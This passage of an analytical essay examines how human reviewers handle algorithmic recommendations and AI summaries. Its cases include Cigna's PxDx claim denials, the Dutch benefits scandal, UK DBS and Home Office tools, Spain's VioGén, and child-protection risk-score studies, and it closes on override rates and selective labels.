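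Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. The extra patents were probably weaker. After examiners received promotions that cut their time per application, inventors with new US patents were less likely to get protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application.

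The additional mistakes seem to have been mostly patents that should not have been granted. US law presumes that an application qualifies for a patent, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent. Granting requires essentially no justification, while rejecting requires a search and a written argument. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by examiners who were short of time. Hurried reviewers of ranked cases may well also choose whichever outcome needs no explanation. They could confirm the suspicion in a high-scoring fraud case, or reject a job application near the bottom of a shortlist.

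Individual patent examiners have little control over how much time they get. The patent office measures their output against a quota every two weeks, so extra hours on one application must come from another. When Frakes and Wasserman wrote, the office had left most of the time allotments largely unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010. According to Jotwell, the two researchers later estimated that more examination time would cost $660 million a year but save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation costs. Someone who wants to know why an examiner missed an earlier invention may therefore need to question the people who set the hours.

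### Tiredness, order and rare cases

Reviewers may also become less careful as the day goes on, but this is difficult to prove. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso found that the share of favourable rulings in Israeli parole hearings fell from about 65% to almost zero during each session, then recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of the hearings was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, often came last in a session.

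Reviewer fatigue is hard to measure when staff work through a ranked list. They read the cases most likely to need action first, so they will find fewer such cases in the afternoon even if they are as alert as they were in the morning. To measure fatigue, an organisation would have to give some reviewers the files in a different order.

The evidence that people miss rare targets is firmer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the tools they were looking for when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Naito expects accurate AI systems to have a similar effect, because reviewers check less when errors are rare and so miss a larger share of them.

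Extra review places will be less valuable than the worked example suggests if reviewers become less watchful where cases needing action are scarce. Such cases were much scarcer among the second 200 than among the first, but the example assumed that reviewers with 30 minutes per case would recognise the same share of them in both. If reviewers recognise a smaller share in the second 200, doubling the staff hours will find fewer than 70 cases.

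### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A patent examiner has hours for each application, but doctors at the US health insurer Cigna may have spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied over two months in 2022. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum based this figure on company documents, in an article later reproduced in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). They reported that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in that period. One medical director denied about 60,000 in a single month. The process, known as PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), allowed doctors to reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

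At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time altogether. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna Healthcare (2023) said that media reports had misrepresented the process. It described PxDx as software that checks whether Cigna's published policies cover a procedure for the diagnosis codes on the claim. Cigna said it uses the software after treatment, for about 50 relatively low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels. It said that it automatically pays most claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that most patients whose claims are denied this way owe nothing extra, because doctors in its network should not bill them. Cigna did not say how long its doctors spend on a denial.

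The reply matters for judging the harm. It also suggests a defence of the speed, since comparing two codes may take only a second and require no medical judgement. But then the doctor contributes almost nothing to the denial, because a doctor who never opens the file cannot notice that a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, or that the notes contain a reason for the test that the code does not show.

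Policyholders sued Cigna over its use of algorithms to deny health claims. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed parts of the suit but let the allegations of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue. Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether care was necessary. A company that promises a doctor's judgement may therefore have to defend how much time it gives the doctor to review each case.

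In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label makes little difference to whether the review is adequate, because a fixed rule can send doctors as many cases as a trained model can. In August 2026 Cigna and the two named plaintiffs were still gathering evidence, and in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) they asked the court for more time. The court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action or whether the reviews were adequate.

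### A suspicion without its reasons

More time would not have helped Cigna's doctors much unless they used it to open the file. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to give benefit applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why a score was high.

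Amnesty also found that the model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official who did not know that citizenship had raised a family's score could not object to it or discount it. The tax authority has since stopped using the model.

Withholding a model's reasoning can be sensible, as it may be for Canada's visa officers. The Dutch officials were in a worse position because they knew from the selection itself that the model had marked the case as suspicious, but they had no means of testing that conclusion. An ordinary family's file may contain an unexplained payment or a missing signature, and an official trying to work out why the model had selected the file could easily mistake one of these for the reason.

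To test a score, a reviewer would at least need to know which facts raised it, where those facts came from and how old they are. Knowing how precise the ranking is would also help. In the worked example, 130 of the top 200 cases need no action. Reviewers who know this will expect most of their cases to need no action, but if they know only that the cases are "high risk", they may expect the opposite. Even with all this information, reviewers may not judge independently. Naito cites research in which explanations often failed to reduce automation bias.

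### Summaries placed before the file

Caseworkers may also receive too much information to read comfortably, and some agencies now use language models to summarise it. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) maintains the UK lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Employers and others refer people to it, and a triage team looks at each referral first. In October 2026 the DBS published a transparency record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes and analyses that record.

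The tool summarizes the evidence in every referral that arrives through the online portal and cites the source document for each point. The summary is attached to the case when the caseworker first opens it. According to the record, triage caseworkers still review the evidence and "make all decisions as before".

DBS caseworkers have far more time than Cigna's doctors did. The DBS reports about 1,200 cases a month for a team of about 16, or about 75 per caseworker. If triage is their only work, that leaves around two hours for each case. Whether that is enough depends on the length of the file.

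Before the current public trial, the DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages, and finally on about 140 real cases, less than an eighth of one month's referrals. Illingworth points out that the DBS has not published an accuracy figure.

The DBS lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk and proposes to reduce it through training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that all of these amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. The objection applies less well to quality assurance, which could reveal a problem if the checker read the file before seeing the summary, but the general concern is reasonable. In *Bias in the Loop*, an article about fraud detection, Ugale (2026) argues that over-reliance on a risk score is a predictable result of making decisions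 under pressure, and that agencies should treat it as a design problem.

Illingworth's objection about omissions is more serious. The tool's automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the tool retrieved, but not whether those were the right passages. A summary could leave out the most important page in the file and still pass. A caseworker can catch an invented statement by checking its citation, but would have to read the rest of the file to find an omission.

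An omission from the summary can also end a case early. If the DBS intends to bar someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they have a chance to point out a mistake. But if a caseworker closes a referral at triage because the summary left out a serious allegation, the person under suspicion has no reason to complain, and the children who might be at risk are unlikely to know about the referral.

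The mandatory reading may also conflict with the purpose of the technology. In its business plan for 2025–26, the DBS said it would use AI and other assistive technology to free up staff for more timely barring decisions. In the next year's plan, the DBS (2026) said it wanted automation and AI to reduce manual effort and improve teams' accuracy and capacity. A summary might save some time by helping caseworkers find their way around a long file. But if they read every document as carefully as before, the saving will be modest. If the team starts closing cases much faster, the DBS should check how long caseworkers spend on the source documents.

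The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interviews. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22%) failed. The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2026) reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

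In response, the Home Office told *WIRED* that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, according to *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The article adds that the borders inspectorate had asked Open Rights Group for more information. A failed summary need not lead to a wrong decision if the caseworker also reads the interview transcript. Illingworth, however, describes the summary as what the decision maker actually reads. If that is the usual practice, the failure rate is much more worrying, and a rule against using the tool in isolation does not show how often caseworkers open the transcript.

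### The effort of disagreeing

Some reviewers have the time and information to see that a recommendation is wrong, and the formal power to reject it, but still find it easier to agree. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool may encourage this. The department told the ICO in 2024 that IPIC applies business rules to immigration records and recommends the next action to consider. Managers can narrow the results to suit operational priorities. Staff receive them in order of priority and accept or reject each recommendation.

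The *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that Home Office officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation from IPIC but could accept one without an explanation. The Home Office has said that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, and that IPIC is not a trained model, does no profiling and makes no automated decisions. Privacy International (2025), a campaigning organisation, complained to the ICO about IPIC and another Home Office tool in August 2025. It has published redacted training manuals with its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

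Requiring officials to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation is defensible because it discourages rejections based on prejudice or habit and gives managers something to examine later. However, acceptances leave no similar record, so an auditor could read why one official rejected a recommendation but not why another accepted one.

Writing a reason for each rejection takes up review time, so reviewers can correct a smaller share of a tool's errors when it makes more of them. Suppose an official has ten hours to review 100 recommendations, and needs five minutes to read each case and another ten to write a reason for each rejection. Reading all the cases takes 500 of the 600 minutes, which leaves time for ten rejections. That is enough if ten recommendations are wrong. If thirty are wrong, the official can recognise all thirty but has time to reject only ten, unless they read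 some of the other cases less carefully.

Reviewers may leave a default in place even when changing it takes little writing. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the system calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the woman receives. Officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that they left it unchanged in about 95% of cases. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, so the figure describes the earlier system.

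The 95% figure does not prove that officers followed the system blindly, because careful officers would also have kept the calculated level most of the time if it was usually right. A more informative figure would be how often officers kept the level when they had evidence against it. Studies of child protection workers, who also see a score alongside the facts of a case, address this more directly.

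An officer who doubts VioGén's risk level might still leave it alone, because the officer is easier to blame for a wrong override than for accepting a wrong score. Suppose the system calculates a medium risk and the officer suspects that the danger is greater. Raising the level commits scarce police time, and the record shows who made the change. If no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the extra protection prevented one or was unnecessary. If the officer keeps the medium level and an attack does follow, the record shows that the officer followed the system.

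This incentive can also lead reviewers to reject a recommendation, which may help explain why judges in Kentucky and Virginia so often overrode recommendations to release defendants. Judges may face public criticism if someone they release commits a crime, but they are less likely to be criticised for detaining someone unnecessarily, because nobody can observe that the person would have committed no crime if released. Reviewers probably tend towards the choice they are less likely to be blamed for. For the judges, that could mean rejecting the recommendation, but for an official who must justify rejections and not acceptances, it usually means agreeing.

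## What reviewers do with a score

The 95% figure doesn't show whether police officers who accept nearly every risk level VioGén calculates are careful or passive. To tell the difference, researchers need cases in which the score was wrong, the reviewer could have noticed, and someone later worked out the correct score. A child protection hotline in Pennsylvania produced such cases by accident. Two other US counties have since hosted randomised trials, so child protection offers unusually good evidence about how people use a score.

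### Allegheny County's hotline

In Allegheny County, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to a family when someone reports suspected neglect. Since August 2016, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that gives each report a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records with public services. Screeners can also look up those records themselves. The county must investigate every report of abuse as state law defines it, so the tool plays no part in those decisions.

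*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the original version. For every child on a report, it predicted whether the child would be living away from home after an investigation and whether someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest of all these scores.

The second prediction, whether a child would be reported again, turned out to be a poor guide to danger. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explained that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. In December 2018 the county introduced a new version with a different target (the department's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). Later versions predict only removal from the home. A screener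 who rejected a high score in the early years might therefore have been right even if the software had calculated it correctly.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the county's rules for handling scores. If a report scores above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice with no number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves closing the report. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a notice recommends closing the report, but the screener can start an investigation without asking anyone. For all other reports, the screener sees a number and no recommendation. The county has changed the exact thresholds over time.

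The tool changed which families the county investigated more than how many. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared decisions before and after the launch in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer analysis with almost the same title as the first. For reports that the model flagged for a default investigation, or would have flagged before the launch, the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77%. For all other reports, it fell from 61% to 49%. The overall rate changed much less, from 63% to 57%, probably because the county has a limited number of investigators.

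### What screeners did with wrong scores

After the launch, the county discovered that its software had been miscalculating some scores. When the tool looked up a family's history, the database sometimes returned a zero even when the records contained earlier events. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low, and a few were too high.

The researchers could later calculate most of the scores correctly and compare them with the ones screeners saw. Suppose two reports showed a 13, but one should have shown an 18. Screeners who relied only on the displayed score would investigate reports like these equally often. Screeners who also listened to the call and read the records would more often investigate the ones that should have shown an 18.

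Screeners were more likely to investigate a report when its displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These additional investigations usually seem to have been justified. Among the investigated families in that range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

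It is less clear that screeners could resist a score that was too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged for default investigation and 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues took the difference as a sign that screeners were spotting errors. But Fogliato and colleagues counted only 41 mistaken flags, so the 57% rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

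The longer analysis also accounted for the type of allegation, the individual screener and the month. In that analysis, mistaken flags seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the resulting investigations led to help for the family less often than similar ones did. Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a hint of automation bias, which the small sample cannot confirm. Screeners could also add an investigation on their own but needed a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged one.

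A "wrong" score in these studies is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data. The screeners had the correct data in another system, so they were well placed to notice that something was missing. The studies do not show whether they would notice a score that was calculated correctly but was a poor measure of the family's risk, for example because the model had learned from biased decisions. The fault also did not affect families at random. Those whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk than others with the same correct score, which may have made them easier to recognise.

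Outsiders could study the fault only because the county disclosed it. De-Arteaga and colleagues praise the county's openness and say that such faults are common but rarely disclosed. The screeners could hardly have reported the fault, because the tool displayed a score without the facts behind it. Showing those facts might have exposed the zeros, but it might also have led screeners to trust the display, stop opening the original records and so miss more of the errors.

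### Whether experience matters

Many of the screeners in the glitch studies had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to assessing a family's records without a score. A person hired today sees the score from the start, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say whether they would catch the same errors. If the ability to catch these errors depends on having worked without the tool, it will gradually disappear as these screeners leave.

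Screeners may not have learned much about risk from years in the job. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that screeners did not find out what happened to families after their decisions, so they had little opportunity to improve.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 29 screeners who had handled at least 20 calls both before and after the tool's launch, and calculated how much more often each investigated reports about Black children than reports about White children. Several had very large gaps before the launch. Afterwards the screeners' gaps were more similar, which suggests that the tool restrained the most extreme screeners. We cannot tell from this whether it restrained new or experienced staff more.

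### Racial gaps before and after the tool

Studies of Allegheny differ on whether the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues found a gap of nine percentage points both before and after the launch. Screeners investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the launch, and 62% and 53% afterwards.

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a much larger set of 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. They found that the county had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports involving Black children than those involving White children, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points. The larger study is the better guide because the smaller one was too imprecise to rule out a change of that size. However, its yearly results show that the gap fell sharply when the tool was introduced and then widened again,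 though not to its original size.

The reduction was largest and lasted longest among the reports with the highest scores, where the gap between Black and White families narrowed by six points, or about 65%. The county investigates these reports by default, so the default probably did more than the score itself to make decisions about the two groups more alike.

A smaller gap would be harmful if it came from leaving endangered Black children uninvestigated, so Rittenhouse and colleagues checked two kinds of apparent mistake. In the first, a screener closed a report and a child entered foster care within six months. As a share of all neglect reports, these cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for White families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. In the second, an investigation substantiated no allegation. These cases fell from 21.7% to 17.8% for White families and from 24.8% to 20.2% for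 Black families. The second kind of mistake became more common among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Such measures miss children who were harmed at home without the authorities finding out. One of the three researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped develop the tool. The data and methods are open to criticism like those of any other study, but it would be reassuring if a team with no connection to the tool found the same reduction.

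Both groups of researchers agree that the screeners did not just follow the model's ranking. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of reports strictly in order of displayed score, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. That is a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of nine. The county would also have investigated 65% of reports about families in poorer neighbourhoods and 54% of those about families elsewhere. When screeners made the decisions, those rates were 58% and 57%.

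Other researchers have made a similar comparison, and Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that it is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people. This is a fair defence of the county's present practice. The comparison is still useful to anyone proposing that staff follow the score more closely, because it suggests which families staff would then investigate more often.

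### Objections from outside the county

The tool draws on records that include births, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), mental health care, drug treatment, jail and probation. A family that pays for a private therapist appears less in these records than one that relies on the county, even if both have the same difficulties. De-Arteaga and colleagues worry that the tool could disadvantage people for having sought the government's help.

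The Associated Press reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the tool's scores, so they can never be sure what part the algorithm played. A parent may therefore face an investigation that a screener would not have started without the default, and have no way to find out.

Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, has defended the tool by saying that workers should not have to make some 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a news digest from the criminal justice association NCJA. The county commissioned an independent evaluation of the tool's first version. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, say it found reduced racial disparities but less clear results for children's welfare.

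Dalton's argument is a good reason to give screeners a summary of the records, but it does not explain why a family must never learn the score. The county could keep the tool and still tell parents, after an investigation ends, whether a default triggered it.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

All the Allegheny studies look back at decisions the county had already made, so other changes might explain part of what they found. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by running a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about six social workers met there every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they chose about 30%. The team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for a randomly selected group of families, but the screen showed no score for the rest. Families stayed in the same group if someone reported them again.

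The model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new report. Workers could already look up nearly all the information behind the score. They were free to ignore the score, but their notes show that they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which suit the purpose because child protection workers do not create them and cannot change them by opening more or fewer cases. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors associate with maltreatment into an index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who did not.

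The abstract gives a 29% reduction in injuries, but the paper's detailed results give 21%, from an average of 0.17 hospital admissions per child to about 0.13. The 21% figure is the better one to use, though it is uncertain. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The evidence for the combined index is a little stronger, since the corresponding probability is 4.6%. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in the index before the trial, but had not specified how they would combine them.

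The effect was largest among the children who suffered most. Without the score, 1.5% of children ended up in the worst-affected 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.6% when the score was available. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance either, so another trial needs to confirm it.

### How the score helped without being followed

The Colorado teams did not investigate more families when they had the score, nor did they shift their investigations towards families with high scores. A child with a score of 19 was about as likely to receive a visit as a child with a score of 5, whether or not the team could see the score.

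Some of this is easy to explain. State law ties an investigation to what the caller has just reported, so a family with a long history does not meet the legal standard if the new report describes nothing abusive. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had been the subject of an investigation in the previous year, and another visit might have added little.

The teams nevertheless chose better with the score. Because the groups were random, Grimon and Mills could compare the children whom teams decided not to investigate in each group. Those children later suffered less harm when the team had seen the score, which suggests that those teams left fewer endangered children unvisited. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores and 6% in the other group.

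The meeting notes suggest how this happened. Teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. The differences were modest, about four percentage points for each group of words. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised a disorganised family history and so let the team give more attention to the new allegation. Consistent with this, nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those whose notes recorded uncertainty. The researchers could not rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded people to consider the family's past.

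In this trial, the team gained from a model that used less information than they had. The score covered the family's history, and the workers could add what the caller had said. They also knew which information the model left out. A tool that also used information from the call might have been more accurate alone but left the team less to add.

The trial's results on race are more tentative because it included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. With the score, they investigated the two groups at similar rates.

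### A second trial with a different result

Supervisors in Northampton County responded to a risk score as its designers would probably expect. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received the score with the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

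Supervisors in Northampton gave more attention and services to high-scoring children, while teams in Colorado, at each score level, found better reasons for choosing among children. This may be because they were making different decisions. A supervisor dividing attention and services among cases can reasonably give more to a family with a troubling history. A Colorado team had to decide whether a new report justified an investigation at all, and the model did not use any information from that report. The Colorado teams also had to discuss each case and agree unanimously, which may have reduced the score's influence. Neither trial tested these explanations.

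The two trials also measured success differently. A fall in later reports is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the additional foster placements, because a new report about a home is less likely once the child has left it. Hospital records are less affected by this problem. In Colorado, the score had no detectable effect on foster placements or later reports, even though hospital visits suggested that children were safer.

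The difference matters when a parent asks for an explanation. If the score led a Northampton supervisor to move a child into foster care, someone has to be able to defend the score's accuracy, because it is part of the justification. In Colorado, the reasons for an investigation should usually be in the caller's report and the team's notes, which a court or manager could examine without having to know how the model works.

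### Whether a high score should be binding

Some agencies might respond to the Colorado results by requiring an investigation above a certain score. When the Colorado teams could see the score, such a rule would mainly have added investigations of families who did not need them. Grimon and Mills looked at children with the highest score, 20, whom the teams had decided not to investigate. Among teams that could see the score, these children later suffered only about 0.1 standard deviations more harm than average on the index, because the teams had already found most of the children in danger. The difference was almost 0.6 standard deviations when teams could not see the score, and a rule would then have caught many of these children.

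Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, are more sympathetic to firmer rules because they found that the influence of a voluntary score can fade. They studied a county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to send more families to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They found no such effects for high-risk families. The effects weakened over time, even though teams consulted the score more often.

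They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default unless the team gives reasons not to. Without such a default, they argue, staff may come to disregard the tool, or may learn enough from it that they no longer need it.

The paper's evidence is weaker than that of the two trials. It claims to compare the change in morning decisions after the launch with the change in afternoon decisions, but it also reports that unreliable timestamps made it impossible to separate mornings from afternoons before the launch. After the launch, teams investigated 48% of morning reports and 37% of afternoon ones, even though the average scores were the same. Without reliable earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of this difference came from the score and how much already existed.

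The case for a binding rule therefore depends on its purpose. If staff already see the score and discuss it, the evidence from Colorado gives little reason to expect that a binding rule would protect more children. There is some reason to expect, based on Allegheny, that a default would make decisions about similar families more consistent, though it could also lead to needless investigations when the flag is wrong.

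### Less encouraging evidence

Results from more places are mixed. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise a study of data from 121 counties that found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments. It found that racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. Haim and Vaithianathan also describe research in which some counties within one state investigated more poor families after adopting such tools, while others saw smaller disparities. In both cases, staff used the tools after an investigation had begun, so the results may not apply to hotlines. Comparisons across counties also cannot show what an individual worker saw or did.

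In Green and Chen's experiment, online participants used a risk assessment to help predict how defendants awaiting trial and loan applicants would behave. Some ways of presenting the assessment improved the predictions. But whichever version they saw, participants could not judge how accurate the assessment or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the assessment more when it performed better.

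The participants were not professionals and had only a short profile of each person, so they had little knowledge beyond the model's inputs. Hotline staff in Allegheny could hear the caller's account and open the original records. This difference probably explains much of the contrast. People seem to correct a score best when they have relevant information that did not go into it, and without it they may have no way to tell that the score is wrong.

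On this view, a recruiter who reads the same CV that the model scored is more like the laboratory participants than the hotline staff. An interview or work sample would give the recruiter other evidence to check the score against, but in many hiring processes these come only after the ranking has removed most applicants.

### What an override rate can show

Organisations often have only one figure about their reviewers' independence, the share of recommendations they override. This figure combines two very different actions:

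*override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones overridden) + (share that are right × share of right ones overridden)*

Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which ten are wrong. The table shows what happens with three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong final decisions |
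|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides ten cases at random | 10% | 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Checks each case against the file | 10% | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The second and third reviewers have the same override rate, but the second makes more than four times as many wrong decisions as the third and does worse than the first, who accepts everything. A regulator who demanded a minimum override rate would be satisfied with both the second and third reviewers, and might encourage the first to override cases at random.

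The right override rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. A careful reviewer would override very few scores if the tool made 2 mistakes in 100, and far more if it made 30.

A high override rate can be misleading evidence of reviewers' independence. In Allegheny, screeners declined to investigate 34% of flagged reports, but that rate is almost useless for judging how well they detect bad scores. They declined 43% of the reports flagged by mistake. Because few flags were mistaken, they must also have declined about a third of the correctly flagged reports, so most of their overrides had nothing to do with the software fault. Those overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because a family can have a high score and still be the subject of a trivial report.

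In Colorado, the hospital records suggest that the tool was protecting children, but an override rate would have been misleading. If a high score counts as a recommendation to investigate, the teams rejected about 70% of those recommendations, and they would have rejected about as many without seeing the scores. A manager might have concluded from this that the tool was useless and cancelled it.

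To find out whether review works, an organisation has to know which scores were wrong and count how often reviewers overrode them. It should also count overrides of correct scores, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every score. Software faults like Allegheny's provide this information only by luck, and only when the agency saves the scores that staff saw instead of keeping just the latest corrected ones.

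An employer could test whether a recruiter notices wrong scores by adding invented applications to the queue, some scored plainly too high or too low for the qualifications described. The errors would have to resemble those the tool really makes. If they all came from missing data, as in Allegheny, the recruiter might pass the test and still accept every score that undervalued an unusual career.

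Deliberate errors are harder to justify when someone could be hurt. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would be unethical to experiment with false scores on live reports of child abuse, which is one reason the accidental fault was valuable. An agency could instead ask staff to review closed cases with altered scores, though they may be more careful when they know it is a test. It could also withhold the score for a random group of cases, as the Colorado trial did. This would show whether people decide better with the score than without it, but not who catches errors.

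In both Allegheny and Colorado, people considered reports across the whole range of scores, so they could correct scores that were too low. Reviewers who see only the cases above a cut-off cannot do this for the cases below it.

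## Auditing the cases that nobody reviewed

After one round of reviews, the agency in the worked example has results for 200 cases. Its staff took action on 56 of them (28%) and never opened the other 800 files. Thirty of the unread cases need action, but the agency's records would look the same if the number were 5 or 300. A manager therefore cannot tell from the 28% rate how much better the ranking is than an arbitrary order, because that also depends on the unread files.

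### How a ranking seems to confirm itself

The cause is the selective labels problem, named after *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper that uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so nobody can directly check a prediction about someone the judge detained. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive, especially where earlier decisions screened people in or out. In child protection, for example, the authorities observe some outcomes, such as foster care placement, only for reports that a screener sent for investigation (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023).

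This makes it hard to test whether a new model would improve on current practice, because the test data come from the same decision process that the model is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

The problem gets worse when an organisation retrains the model on its own findings. Predictive policing software sends officers to neighbourhoods where it predicts crime, and the arrests they make there become new data for the software. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such software can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it. *Beyond Ads* (2021) describes the same risk for inspections, where an algorithm might keep choosing the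 same facilities and leave out one that pollutes more often.

Retraining can go badly wrong even when every case the organisation reviews turns out as predicted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, which can be illustrated with a lender. All the applicants would repay, but the model gives slightly higher scores to the 10% who have a certain trait, so the lender approves only them. They repay, and retraining on their loans raises their scores further. The model is so simple that raising one group's score lowers the other's, so the remaining 90% end up with the lowest score the model allows. If the model had been trained on repayments from all the applicants, it would have favoured neither group.

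The example shows what can happen, but not how often. As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants' files in the training data and assuming the worst about their unknown outcomes, within set limits. In simulated lending, this worked nearly as well as knowing every outcome. But someone has to supply the limits, and a lender that knows nothing about the people it rejected can only say that their chance of repaying is between 0 and 100%.

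Other statistical methods face a similar obstacle. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who see more than the file contains, such as a judge who has watched the defendant in court. When they do, the method gives a range of possible answers. A single answer requires further assumptions, including that every kind of case had some chance of selection. A strict cut-off violates this assumption because cases below it have no chance of review.

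Sometimes another institution has recorded the outcomes of cases that staff did not review. In the Colorado trial, hospital records covered children whether or not a social worker had visited them. An agency without such records has to review some of those cases itself.

### How many unread files to check

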